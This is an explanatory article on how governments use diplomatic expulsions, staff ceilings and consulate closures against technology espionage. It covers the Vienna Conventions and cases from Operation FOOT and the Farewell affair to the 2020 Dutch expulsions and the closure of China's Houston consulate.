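# Diplomatic expulsions and consulate closures as retaliation for technology espionage

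## What a government can do when foreign diplomats spy

A diplomatic expulsion is an order by one government that an official of another government leave the country. States expel officials for many reasons, but the most common during the Cold War was espionage. Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, counted more than 1,500 Soviet officials, most of them intelligence officers, whom at least 79 countries expelled between 1946 and 1991. A government can also close a foreign state's consulate, a branch office, usually outside the capital, that handles visas, trade and help for that state's citizens. Governments can take both measures because foreign officials may stay only as long as their host consents. In diplomatic law, the state that posts the officials is called the sending state and their host is called the receiving state.

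Technology espionage is the secret collection, by or for a state, of technical knowledge held by foreign firms, laboratories or armed forces, such as a radar design or a process for making chips. A newer target is the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable hardware and software. An intelligence service can buy either kind of secret from an insider, or break into a network from its own country. Expulsion directly removes only people who hold a post inside the receiving state.

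### Why spies hold diplomatic posts

Some intelligence officers declare themselves to the host government and work with its own services. Others work under official cover, meaning they hide behind an official job such as embassy secretary or trade delegate. Still others pose as business people, students or journalists, and the most deeply hidden of these live under false names and nationalities. According to *How Spies Operate*, a public guide from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, these officers are called "illegals" because they have no diplomatic immunity.

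Chris Costa, a former US army counterintelligence officer, says in PoliticsHome's *what is the future of legal spies* that every country with a mature intelligence service puts officers abroad under diplomatic cover. According to *The CIA confirmed the hacking of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, this cover gives an officer a fairly secure base in the embassy, encrypted communications with headquarters and, usually, some immunity, so that an arrest during an operation does not end in prison or execution. But an observant local service can often work out which of the embassy's secretaries are intelligence officers and follow them.

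Diplomatic immunity limits how a host government can respond to spying. Riehle explains that a receiving state cannot jail or prosecute a diplomat unless the sending state waives immunity, which no sending state ever does for espionage. In July 2026, Italy arrested two people on charges of passing classified information to a Russian agent. The same week, it accused two military attachés at the Russian embassy of espionage but only ordered them to leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Italy expels two Russian embassy staff over spying case* (2026).

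A counterintelligence service that has identified a spy under diplomatic cover may also prefer to let him stay. Ferenc Katrein, a former director of operations in Hungarian counterintelligence, told the journalist Szabolcs Panyi that an agency always has to choose between building a case that could end in expulsion and trying to turn the spy. Expulsion makes less sense if the agency has already turned two or three of his agents. Even without recruiting anyone, a service that follows a known officer learns whom he meets, as Khaosod English's *Spies Posing as Diplomats Have a Long History* (2018) also notes. If he were expelled, the service would not know his replacement. The number of expulsions is therefore a poor guide to how many spies a government has found.

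### What the two Vienna Conventions allow

Most of the law comes from two treaties. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covers embassies, and the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations covers consulates.

Under the 1961 treaty, the police may not arrest or detain a diplomat (Article 29) and the criminal courts may not try one (Article 31). In return, Article 41 requires everyone with these privileges to respect the receiving state's laws and keep out of its internal affairs, and it bars the sending state from using the embassy for purposes incompatible with a mission's functions. Article 9 provides the remedy for a breach. The receiving state can declare a diplomat persona non grata (unwelcome), or any other member of the embassy's staff not acceptable, at any time, even before the person arrives, and "without having to explain its decision". The sending state must then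 recall the person or end their functions at the mission. If it refuses, or fails to act within a reasonable period, the receiving state may stop recognising the person as a member of the mission.

The idea is older than the 1961 treaty. Moritani and Akiyama (2023), in *Securitisation behind persona non grata*, describe it as a way of reconciling a state's sovereign right to decide which foreigners it admits with the immunity owed to another sovereign's representatives. They add that the treaty's negotiators barely discussed whether a state should have to give reasons, because many governments assumed that it should not.

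The fullest judicial account of the remedies for spying by diplomats comes from the International Court of Justice (1980), which ruled on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Militants seized the embassy in November 1979 and took its staff hostage, and Iran's leaders endorsed their actions. Iran's foreign minister pointed to 25 years of alleged American interference, including the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. The court replied that such allegations would be no defence even if Iran proved them, because diplomatic law already provides ways to deal with embassy staff who spy or meddle. Iran could have declared American diplomats persona non grata or broken off relations, but it had done neither.

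The judges also explained why Article 9 does not require the receiving state to give reasons. A diplomat's legitimate work includes finding out about conditions in the receiving state "by all lawful means" (Article 3), and it is hard to say exactly when that becomes espionage, and often harder to prove it. The Court called the remedies "entirely efficacious", reasoning that a diplomat who stays on will soon lose recognition, and his immunity with it, and so will leave in his own interest. This is persuasive as an account of how to get a diplomat out of the country, but it does not address the information he has already sent home.

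Governments use their freedom to say little when they expel diplomats. On 23 October 2026 Austria expelled four Russian diplomats. Its foreign ministry said they had "engaged in activities incompatible with their diplomatic status", the stock phrase for spying, and gave no details, according to ABC News' *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says* (2026). Austrian law at the time punished foreign espionage only when it targeted Austrian interests, a serious gap because Vienna hosts many international organisations. But a government can expel a diplomat without having a crime to charge. Riehle notes that vague accusations let the Soviet Union dismiss them as unfounded and use them as propaganda about Western aggressiveness.

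Consulates have a weaker legal position than embassies. Under Article 4 of the 1963 treaty, a state may open a consulate only with the consent of the receiving state, which must also approve its seat, class and district. The treaty sets out no procedure for withdrawing that consent, but governments treat the power to close a consulate as following from Article 4. Article 27 requires the receiving state to keep protecting a closed post's premises and archives. As with diplomats, Article 23 lets the receiving state declare consular officers persona non grata without giving reasons.

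Consular officers also have less protection than diplomats. They are immune from the courts only for acts they perform as part of their consular functions (Article 43), and the police may hold them before trial for a grave crime if a judicial authority so decides (Article 41). A receiving state can therefore, in principle, prosecute a consul who buys secrets more easily than a diplomat who does so. Moritani and Akiyama observe, however, that states tend to give consuls more protection than they have to, for the sake of good relations. They treat a 2022 case in Vladivostok, in which Russia detained a Japanese consul, possibly illegally, and declared him persona non grata, as a departure from normal politics.

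### From a quiet request to a break in relations

A receiving state can take the following measures, listed from mild to severe. The order is approximate, since a large expulsion can hurt the sending state more than the loss of a small consulate.

| Measure | What the sending state loses | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet request to leave | One officer, without publicity | Article 9 (1961) or 23 (1963), or an informal word |
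| Public expulsion | One or a few officers, and some reputation | Article 9 (1961) or 23 (1963) |
| Staff ceiling | Posts as well as people | Article 11 (1961) or 20 (1963) |
| Mass expulsion | Many officials at once, some with no part in the operation | Article 9 (1961) or 23 (1963) |
| Consulate closure | A whole office and its staff | Article 4 (1963) |
| Break in relations | The embassy | Article 2 (1961), under which relations rest on mutual consent |

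Nobody knows how common the quiet request is. Riehle's best clue is a State Department list, declassified in 2011, of 94 Soviet officials whom the United States expelled between 1946 and 1983. Washington had never announced 24 of those expulsions. Silence protects the counterintelligence operation that found the spy and spares both governments a public dispute.

After an ordinary expulsion, the sending state can usually nominate a replacement. A staff ceiling prevents this by eliminating the post. After the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, NATO withdrew accreditation from seven people at Russia's mission, refused three pending applications and cut the mission's permanent size from 30 to 20 (Peace Palace Library, 2018). NATO is an alliance rather than a receiving state, but a ceiling would work the same way for an embassy.

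Mass expulsions can nearly empty a mission. In March 1972, after a right-wing junta took power, Bolivia told Moscow to remove 119 officials from its embassy in La Paz, which left fewer than ten. In 1963 the Congo expelled the whole Soviet embassy staff and claimed the right to approve every replacement. Both examples are from Riehle, who also counts more than 700 Russian officials expelled by 34 countries since February 2022. The receiving state can carry out a mass expulsion without knowing exactly who the spies are, but the sending state also loses people who really were issuing visas or negotiating fishing rights.

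A government can close an entire consulate. In 1980, Iran closed the Soviet consulate in Isfahan and made Moscow cut its staff in Tehran. The best-known case involving technology is the US closure of China's Houston consulate in 2020.

The last step is to break off diplomatic relations and demand that the embassy close, which the International Court of Justice described as a "more radical remedy" for abuses that reach serious proportions. Even this does not bring anyone to trial. Eileen Denza recounts in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* that Britain broke off relations with Libya after a gunman inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman in 1984, and that everyone in the building left England protected by immunity. The receiving state must still respect the premises and archives that the diplomats leave behind.

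### Retorsion and reciprocity

Lawyers class expulsions and consulate closures as retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no international obligation of the state that commits them. The definition comes from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, and its examples include limits on normal diplomatic relations. A countermeasure, by contrast, would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. Lawyers disagree about whether peacetime espionage violates international law, but a government that has caught a spy can use retorsion without having to show that the spying was illegal.

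A state whose diplomats are expelled can expel diplomats in return. Eleven days after Italy announced its expulsions in July 2026, Russia gave an assistant defence attaché and another attaché at the Italian embassy three days to leave with their families, "on the basis of reciprocity". Italy's foreign minister protested that Rome had acted against spies while Moscow had acted "without cause", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Expels Italian Diplomats in Tit-for-Tat Move* (2026). He may well have been right about the facts, but Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not require a cause.

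Denza credits reciprocity with much of the 1961 treaty's success. Every state both sends and receives diplomats, so its own people abroad are "in a sense hostages" to its good behaviour at home. Reciprocity also makes expulsion damaging to the state that orders it. Riehle points out that most of the Soviet officials expelled from embassies were intelligence officers, so when Moscow expelled an equal number in reply, the other side lost intelligence assets inside the Soviet Union. Many governments judged expulsion worth that loss, and a country with few officers in Moscow had little to lose. Riehle cites the political scientist Andrew Jordan's argument that expulsions are worth more to the weaker state in an unequal pair, but doubts that this always held.

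The expectation of a reply also affects when governments expel diplomats. In February 2022, the United States expelled 12 Russians from Russia's mission to the United Nations, an action the State Department said had been in development for several months. In the Diplomatic Academy's *Diplomatic Chess or Checkers*, retired US diplomat Robert Downes says he thinks the United States probably waited in part to keep its own people in Russia for as long as possible. Russia expelled 12 Americans in response. A reply does not have to match the original expulsion. When Venezuela expelled a US naval attaché in 2006, the United States expelled someone more senior, the Venezuelan ambassador's chief of staff, and things in Caracas seemed to quieten down for a while.

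### Disrupting, punishing and signalling

A government may expel people to disrupt an operation, to punish the state behind it, or to send a signal to that state and to others. Officials tend not to separate these aims. When NATO cut the Russian mission in 2018, its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the move sent a strong message, had consequences for Russia and reduced its capability for intelligence work. But an expulsion can serve some of these aims and not others. Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez expelled the US ambassador Patrick Duddy in 2008 out of solidarity with Bolivia, which had just expelled the US ambassador there. According to Downes in the Diplomatic Academy, Duddy's conduct in Venezuela had nothing to do with it, so there was no operation to disrupt. A quiet expulsion, by contrast, can end an operation without the rest of the world knowing.

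In a hypothetical case, an attaché at a foreign embassy pays an engineer at a turbine maker for the drawings of a new blade. The receiving state finds out after the last drawing has gone. It arrests the engineer and publicly expels the attaché and nine colleagues, most of whom promote trade or process visas. The expulsions work well enough as a signal, because they make the news and show other governments that the receiving state will act. They are harder to judge as punishment, because the sending state has lost ten embassy staff but gained a design that might have taken it years to develop. They fail as disruption if another officer, who poses as a consultant and holds no diplomatic post, has meanwhile recruited a second engineer at the same firm and carries on collecting. Had the government learned of the attaché's plan earlier and quietly sent him home before he got the first drawing,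 it would have kept the blade design, but no other government would have known that it had acted.

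## Expulsions in which stolen technology was the charge

The stock charge of "activities incompatible with diplomatic status" can mean stealing an engine design or bribing a politician, so technology theft has probably led to more expulsions than the stated charges show. When governments did name it, they often named other offences too.

Britain's removal of 105 Soviet officials on 24 September 1971, code-named Operation FOOT, had mixed grounds. Britain expelled 90 and barred 15 who were out of the country, according to the US State Department's *Expulsion of Soviet Representatives from Foreign Countries, 1970-81* (1982). That spring MI5 had recruited Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer working under cover in the Soviet trade delegation. The Military Intelligence Museum credits him with helping MI5 to identify undercover officers or confirm its suspicions about them. It also describes a secret memorandum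 of July 1971 that put the number of Soviet intelligence officers in Britain at 120 or more, and possibly 200. They had targeted government ministries and commercial projects such as Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, told parliament that the situation had become "intolerable for our national security" (Hansard, 1971). He did not single out technology in public.

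The Department of Trade and Industry opposed the plan, even though it was responsible for British industry. In May 1971 its officials doubted that the spying was serious enough to justify such a drastic response. 1440 Review's *Britain and the Cold War* (2022) says this was because they had not seen MI5's confidential briefings. Douglas-Home had hoped that Moscow would withdraw its officers quietly, and he sent a final warning on 4 August, according to Aspects of History's *Espionage In The UK*. Hughes's *'Giving the Russians a Bloody Nose'* (2006) likewise presents the expulsions as a response both to the growth of Soviet espionage in the 1960s and to Moscow's refusal to answer London's approaches.

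Britain also barred Moscow from replacing the people it had lost. The rule still applied ten years later, when Britain expelled a second secretary, Viktor Lazin. His expulsion left 46 Soviet diplomats in London, the same number as Britain had in Moscow.

The historian Christopher Andrew judges in *The later Cold War*, an essay for MI5's website, that FOOT made Britain a hard target for Soviet intelligence for the first time. The KGB suspended contact with most of its British agents for several years and had to ask Soviet Bloc and Cuban services for help. But it kept Geoffrey Prime, who worked at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and was probably its most important British agent of the 1970s. His handlers had recruited him in Berlin and always met him outside Britain, so the KGB did not need anyone in London to run him. Soviet intelligence later made a limited recovery in Britain. Its main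 successes there seem to have been in scientific and technical espionage, though they were far fewer than in the United States. FOOT therefore appears to have held back technical collection for some years without ending it.

### Farewell and Line X

France's expulsion of 47 Soviet officials in April 1983 is the largest case in which a government made technology the main charge. Gus Weiss describes the background in *Duping the Soviets*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council and took part in some of the events. According to Weiss, Soviet leaders set up Directorate T, a branch of the KGB, in 1970 to collect Western science and technology. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but struggled to turn laboratory results into products, and it was more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics.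 Two Soviet state commissions told Directorate T what to look for, and its operating arm, Line X, collected it.

Line X also worked outside embassies, through the Soviet delegations that toured American firms and laboratories during the détente of the 1970s. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. A group of Soviet computer and electronics specialists obtained visas to visit a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. The request was legal and came too late for the Defense Department to object.

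Western governments had little evidence of an organised programme until 1981, when Colonel Vladimir Vetrov began supplying French intelligence with KGB documents. Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell, was an engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He photographed and handed over about 4,000 documents. They named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations in the West and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. They also showed that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection requirements and had taken Western technology in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981.

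On 5 April 1983 France expelled 45 Soviet diplomatic and military officials and two Soviet correspondents. The US State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987) reports that Western agencies knew all 47 were affiliated with the KGB or the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The French Interior Ministry accused them of a "systematic search on French territory for technological and scientific information", particularly military information. It added that 2,406 Soviet citizens were living in France at the start of 1982, and that about 700 of them probably held official passports. French counterintelligence officials told reporters that around a third of the 700 were professional intelligence officers, which would mean that France expelled roughly one in five of those officers.

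The Farewell documents do not fully explain why France acted when it did. The DST, the French counterintelligence service, had drafted a report on Soviet officers in 1980, before Vetrov supplied anything, and the newspaper *Libération* published 30 names from it after the expulsions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases*, the French services had known the extent of the spying and the names of diplomats involved for at least three years. A former head of French counterintelligence had accused the Foreign Ministry of knowingly overlooking the spying. According to Time's *France humiliates Moscow by expelling 47 Soviet officials*, Mitterrand also waited more than three months before acting on an Interior Ministry report about the Soviet network.

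Noland (1983), reporting from Paris for Cox News Service, describes two possible triggers for the expulsions. About two weeks earlier, police had arrested Patrick Guerrier, a 25-year-old researcher, on charges of giving photocopied documents from an industrial research centre to a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy. The second trigger was political. Mitterrand's Socialists had just done badly in local elections and devalued the franc, and the expulsions showed Washington that having four Communists in his government did not make him soft on Moscow. Vetrov's fate may also have mattered, because by April 1983 France probably no longer had a source in Directorate T to protect. Weiss writes that Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park around January 1982, and that the investigation uncovered his spying, for which he was later executed.

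Moscow complained but expelled no French officials in return. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets blast French expulsion of officials* reported that the news agency Tass called the expulsions "absolutely arbitrary" and that foreign diplomats in Moscow assumed the Soviet Union would soon retaliate in kind. Time later reported that the Kremlin had usually shown such restraint until September 1985, when Britain and the Soviet Union each expelled 31 of the other's representatives. Expulsion did not ruin the career of Nikolai Chetverikov, the head of the KGB in France, who by 1986 was chairman of the Soviet copyright agency.

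According to Weiss, the CIA's deputy director toured Europe to brief NATO governments on Line X, and those governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and agents. That figure combines officers with agents and expulsions with exposures, so it is hard to check. Weiss also writes that Line X operations in Europe collapsed and never recovered. The State Department's count of Soviet officials publicly expelled from European countries did rise, from 23 in 1982 to 82 in 1983, including the 47 from France. Its worldwide total for 1983 is 135, although The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) gives an early State Department figure of 147. But European governments were still expelling Soviet officials for industrial espionage in 1984 and 1986. This suggests that the collapse was less complete than Weiss thought, or that the GRU carried on. Weiss says some GRU officers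 escaped exposure.

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the United States also use the documents to supply Line X with products on its shopping list, altered to work at first and fail later. Weiss reports that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The claim that sabotaged technology blew up a Soviet pipeline is disputed. Weiss mentions no explosion, and the evidence for one is unclear.

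This deception could reduce the value of technology the Soviet Union had already acquired, which expulsions could not do. Weiss argued that it would work even if a double agent exposed it, because the KGB would then distrust everything Line X had collected. The two measures conflicted somewhat, because expelling a Line X officer removed a buyer for the doctored goods.

### Trade officials as buyers

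The State Department's 1987 list also includes many smaller expulsions over technology. Those expelled often worked in a trade mission or an embassy's commercial section, where they had an ordinary reason to talk to firms.

| Expulsion | Soviet officials | What they were after |
|---|---|---|
| France, October 1976 | A commercial officer | Plans for a secret new jet engine |
| Norway, February 1982 | Two trade mission staff | Work on the F-16 fighter, and front companies to re-export American technology |
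| Canada, April 1982 | A trade representative | Communications equipment under a Western export ban |
| Japan, June 1983 | An embassy first secretary | Secrets of major computer firms |
| Denmark, May 1984 | Two engineers in the commercial section | Embargoed electronics and computers |
| Switzerland, July 1986 | An embassy official | Computer technology and university research |

The officer in the French case wore a wig and dark glasses to collect the engine plans at a Paris church, in 1975 according to the State Department's 1982 list. In Japan, two KGB men asked a senior employee of a computer company for secrets and offered him money to set up a consulting firm as cover for illegal exports. The Soviet embassy's science attaché, who reportedly ran a team of 20 KGB officers collecting computer, ceramics and optical fibre technology, left on the same flight as the expelled first secretary.

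The Soviet Union sometimes answered such expulsions with retaliation that barely affected the other country. After Norway expelled three Soviet trade officials in April 1981, reportedly for industrial espionage, the Soviet Union permanently banned two Norwegian diplomats who had already finished their postings in Moscow.

Artificial intelligence was already a target of espionage in the 1980s. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a KGB officer employed by the United Nations Secretariat, on a New York subway platform just after he took three classified documents from an informant. He had paid the informant thousands of dollars for information on robotics, computers and artificial intelligence. As a UN employee, he did not have a diplomat's immunity, so the FBI could arrest him. He left the United States five weeks after his arrest.

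### Economic espionage between allies

In February 1995 France asked five Americans to leave. Four were diplomats, reportedly including the CIA's station chief in Paris, and the fifth had no diplomatic status. Two other embassy employees had already gone home. According to *French expel Americans for spying* (Dejevsky, 1995), the DST accused the Americans in a report of seeking information on space, arms and aviation technology, and on developments in physics, chemistry and biotechnology. The Americans also wanted to know France's position in trade talks on television and telecommunications. According to a report that FAS reproduces, Henri Plagnol, a civil servant who had briefly advised Prime Minister Edouard Balladur, admitted that a woman identified as a CIA agent had paid him about $400 for a five-page paper.

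France first tried to settle the matter in private. The interior ministry summoned the US ambassador, Pamela Harriman, on 26 January, put its request in writing on 1 February and gave her an ultimatum on 10 February. The story appeared in *Le Monde* on 22 February, in an article that Dejevsky thought the interior ministry had clearly helped to prepare. The interior minister, Charles Pasqua, was then in trouble over a telephone-tapping scandal and was Balladur's chief ally in the presidential election. France also had a more substantial grievance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans* reports that CIA spying had cost French companies contracts worth several billion dollars.

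The publicity was unusual, because friendly governments normally send each other's spies home without putting anything on the record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Briber* (1995). Washington had itself nudged two French officials out of the United States after the FBI caught them apparently spying on the makers of the V-22 Osprey, an experimental tilt-rotor aircraft, according to The Independent's *Business spy war erupts between US and France*.

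The United States could have retaliated by expelling France's top intelligence officer in Washington. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Roanoke Times (1995), said this would be unprecedented among allies. The CIA's own losses were the larger consequence. In October 1995 the Los Angeles Times' *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995) reported that the agency had suspended virtually all its operations in France, including work on terrorism and arms smuggling. France may also have told Germany and Italy what it knew. The officers left quietly once the publicity had died down. If these accounts are right, the expulsion of a handful of people did the CIA disproportionate harm, partly because France was a friendly country and much of the agency's work there had nothing to do with French secrets.

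### The Dutch network of 2020

The Dutch government has given one of the fullest official accounts of an expulsion over technology. On 9 December 2020 the foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and told him that two embassy staff were persona non grata. The next day the Dutch domestic intelligence service, AIVD (2020), announced that both men were officers of the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, with diplomatic accreditation. One had built a "substantial network" of sources, all current or former employees in the Dutch high-tech sector, and had paid some of them. His interests included artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology. The other officer had supported him.

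The Dutch interior minister told parliament that the officer had made contact through social media while hiding his identity (Dutch Interior Ministry, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). Erik Akerboom, the head of the AIVD, said there had been fairly intensive contact in more than ten cases (DutchNews, *Russian spies had at least 10 sources, security services say*, 2020). His service had watched the two officers and their sources for some time but told the affected companies only in the week of the announcement, so the companies could not protect themselves until then.

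Besides removing the two Russians, the AIVD confronted their sources to disrupt their activities, and sent official reports to several companies and a higher education institution so that they could act. It also reported one source to the immigration service, which began proceedings against that person. Expulsions alone would probably have done less to break up the network, because a replacement from Moscow could have tried to take over the same sources.

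Prosecuting the sources was harder. Dutch law at the time punished breaches of state, official and trade secrets, but secretly working with a foreign intelligence service was not in itself a crime. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2020) announced that the cabinet wanted to criminalise it.

Nobody has said publicly what semiconductor secrets Russia got. The AIVD thought it "very likely" that the spying had harmed the organisations where the sources worked, and possible that it had damaged the Dutch economy and national security. Akerboom said the AIVD was still trying to establish the extent of the damage. The Russian embassy replied that the Dutch had presented no evidence. On 18 January 2021 Russia expelled two Dutch diplomats, the same number the Netherlands had expelled, and cited reciprocity, according to DutchNews' *Russia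 expels two Dutch diplomats in retaliatory move* (2021).

### When the handler is a diplomat

Several other recent cases closely resemble the Dutch one. In August 2020 Austria expelled a Russian diplomat on suspicion of industrial espionage, the first time it had expelled one on that ground. He had reportedly spied on a high-tech company for years with an Austrian citizen's help, and he invoked his immunity when the authorities wanted him to testify, according to The Moscow Times' *Austria Expels Russian Diplomat Suspected of Industrial Espionage*. In 2021 Germany expelled an SVR officer from Russia's consulate in Munich who had been handling a Russian academic. The expulsion became public only in January 2022, when The Star, in *Germany expelled Russian diplomat over space tech spying* (2022), and other outlets reported it.

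The closest case in 2026 is also German, though it combined technology with military intelligence about the war in Ukraine. In January Germany expelled Russia's deputy military attaché in Berlin, who had been gathering information on the German defence industry, drone tests and drone supplies to Ukraine, according to 112.ua's *Germany Expels Russian Diplomat for Espionage Targeting Drone Data Bound for Ukraine*. Germany said he had overseen a woman it arrested on espionage charges. On 5 February Russia expelled one German diplomat, calling this a "symmetrical response", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Expels German Diplomat in Tit-for-Tat Move* (2026).

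These cases suggest that governments expel accredited officials who personally run a source. The Dutch, Austrian and German cases all fit, as do most of the smaller Soviet ones. But this is partly true by definition, because a government can only expel someone who is in the country. Governments that know about such officials often don't expel them, at least for a long time. France had names in 1980 and acted in 1983. Britain watched the number of Soviet officers grow for years. The timing seems to depend on other things, such as an arrest or a change of mind among the government's leaders.

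Mass expulsions also link individual officials to technology theft less clearly. France never said what each of the 47 people it expelled had done. When it expelled four more Soviet officials in 1986, over spying around the naval port of Brest, Mikhail Gorbachev protested that one was a technical assistant who worked only inside the embassy and knew no foreign language. Gorbachev had an interest in denying the charge, but outsiders could not check either side's account. Handlers are not always diplomats either. In May 1983 Belgium expelled the Soviet director of a joint Belgian-Soviet computer company for seeking secret industrial and military information. In May 2026 Austria expelled three Russian diplomats over an "antenna forest" on the roofs of Russian diplomatic buildings, which could intercept data without a human source (European Pravda, *Austria expelled three Russian diplomats personae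 non gratae over espionage*, 2026). That case concerned intercepted communications rather than technology theft.

Technology can also leave a country without passing through an embassy. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group under its chief to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced AI chips and to gather intelligence on the semiconductor industry. *Belgium's last chip fab was bought, mirrored, then closed* (Stan, 2026) reports that Belgian prosecutors have held a researcher from the chipmaker BelGaN since May 2026 over secrets that allegedly went to a "mirror company" in China, and that they are looking for a second suspect. If the secrets went directly from an employee to a company, Belgium can prosecute the employee but has no diplomat to expel.

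## The closure of China's Houston consulate and other consulate closures

A government can close a foreign consulate instead of expelling particular officials if it objects to what the consulate has done over several years, or would rather not reveal which official was responsible. The United States closed China's consulate in Houston in July 2020, and the first reason it gave was to protect American intellectual property.

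### One week in July 2020

On 21 July the Justice Department made public an indictment of two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, they had broken into the networks of hundreds of companies, governments and other organisations over more than ten years, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the Chinese state. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to steal trade secrets from at least eight victims, including source code, manufacturing processes and the chemical structures of drugs. More recently they had looked for weaknesses in the networks of firms developing COVID-19 vaccines. Both men lived in China, so the United States could not expel them, and the department did not mention a consulate in its account of the case.

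The same day, the United States told China to close the Houston consulate within 72 hours. That night witnesses saw people burning paper in what looked like rubbish bins on the consulate's grounds. Firefighters came, but the people inside did not let them in, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. orders China to close its consulate in Houston* (2020).

On Wednesday State Department spokesperson Morgan Ortagus said the closure was meant to protect "American intellectual property and Americans' private information". Deputy Secretary of State Stephen Biegun gave the Senate a longer list of grievances, citing commercial espionage, China's unequal treatment of American diplomats, businesses and journalists, and its use of American universities to obtain military technology, according to Axios' *U.S. orders China's Houston consulate to close*. China's foreign ministry called the order "outrageous and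 unjustified" and accused the United States of opening Chinese diplomatic pouches. On Thursday it dismissed the allegations as "malicious slander", according to Israel Hayom's *China tells US to close consulate in Chengdu in growing spat* (2020).

On Friday 24 July China ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu, in the south-west, and also gave it 72 hours to do so, according to BAL's *China orders U.S. to close consulate in Chengdu* (2020). A foreign ministry spokesman said that some of the American staff there had interfered in China's internal affairs and endangered its security. In Houston, Chinese officials loaded sacks of documents and other objects onto rented trucks. After the last of them left, US officials forced a door open and went in, as Benarrous, Handley and Ramirez (2020) reported for the news agency AFP. The Chengdu consulate stopped work at 10 a.m. on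 Monday 27 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

China's statement on Chengdu, which appears in Report.az's *China informs US to shut consulate in Chengdu*, also accused the United States of seriously breaching international law and the two countries' consular convention. But China closed the Chengdu consulate by withdrawing its consent for the post, and Biegun had described the Houston order as a withdrawal of consent too. If the Chengdu closure was lawful, it is hard to see how the Houston closure could have been unlawful in itself, though China could defend its own action as a countermeasure.

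### The case that Houston was a hub for research theft

David Stilwell, the State Department's top official for East Asia, told *The New York Times* that the Houston consulate was "at the epicentre" of Chinese efforts to use students to collect research for the military, the *South China Morning Post* reported. John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, said that Houston had long drawn the FBI's attention over intellectual property theft and "was not chosen at random", according to the *Jacksonville Free Press*.

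Three officials made the fullest case for the closure in an anonymous briefing on the Friday. One, an intelligence official, said that the consulate's science and technology collectors were "particularly aggressive, and successful", according to NDTV. A Justice Department official said that consular officials had told researchers at a Texas institution what information to collect. The official added that the closure would disrupt this work and deter other Chinese consulates from similar activity. These remarks come from the State Department transcript, which The Western Journal's *US Officials Bust Open Door of Chinese Consulate; Spying Activity Suspected* quotes at length.

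The officials made few claims that an outsider could check. Stilwell described only one specific incident to *The New York Times*, and it did not involve technology. He said that the consul general and two other diplomats had used false identification to escort Chinese travellers onto a charter flight at a Houston airport, according to the Houston Press. Bloomberg's *Years of Chinese Espionage Prompted Consulate Closing, U.S. Says* (2020) describes two convictions that officials cited at the briefing. Shan Shi had conspired to steal secrets about a foam for deep-water use, and Hongjin Tan had stolen from his employer, an American petroleum company. No public evidence tied either man to the consulate.

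Axios' *How the U.S.-China consulate closures could impact espionage* (2020) quotes a stronger claim from a former senior intelligence official, who said that an intelligence officer at the consulate had recently engaged in "blatant handling" of a source at a large American company. That would resemble the Dutch case of 2020, but governments usually respond to such conduct by expelling the officer. Mark Cohen, a law professor who had worked for the US patent office in Beijing, wrote in China IPR's *The IP Theft Nexus in the Houston Consulate Closing* (2020) that if the government had identified a consular official involved in the theft, he would have expected it to declare that person persona non grata. Officials may have known of such a person and kept quiet to protect their source.

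### People who knew the investigations

The claim about Houston baffled people in the city with direct knowledge of past investigations there. Mara Hvistendahl interviewed some of the doubters for an article in The Intercept, which Radio Free also carries as *Was the Chinese Consulate in Houston Really a Hotbed of Economic Espionage?*. Prosecutors had brought hundreds of cases related to economic espionage nationwide in the previous few years, and only a few had ties to Texas. Gordon Quan, an immigration lawyer who had helped arrange talks between Asian Americans and the FBI's Houston office, called the accusation "more smoke than fire".

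The best-known local inquiry was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center. The FBI spent 17 months on it and gained access to the network accounts of 23 employees. Several researchers resigned, retired or lost their jobs, but prosecutors charged nobody with economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. *The New York Times* obtained a seven-page government document that linked the consulate to efforts to persuade more than 50 local researchers to hand over closely held information. Hvistendahl thought the document was probably referring to the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese recruitment scheme. Most violations that investigators had connected with the scheme were grant fraud or undeclared jobs in China, not theft.

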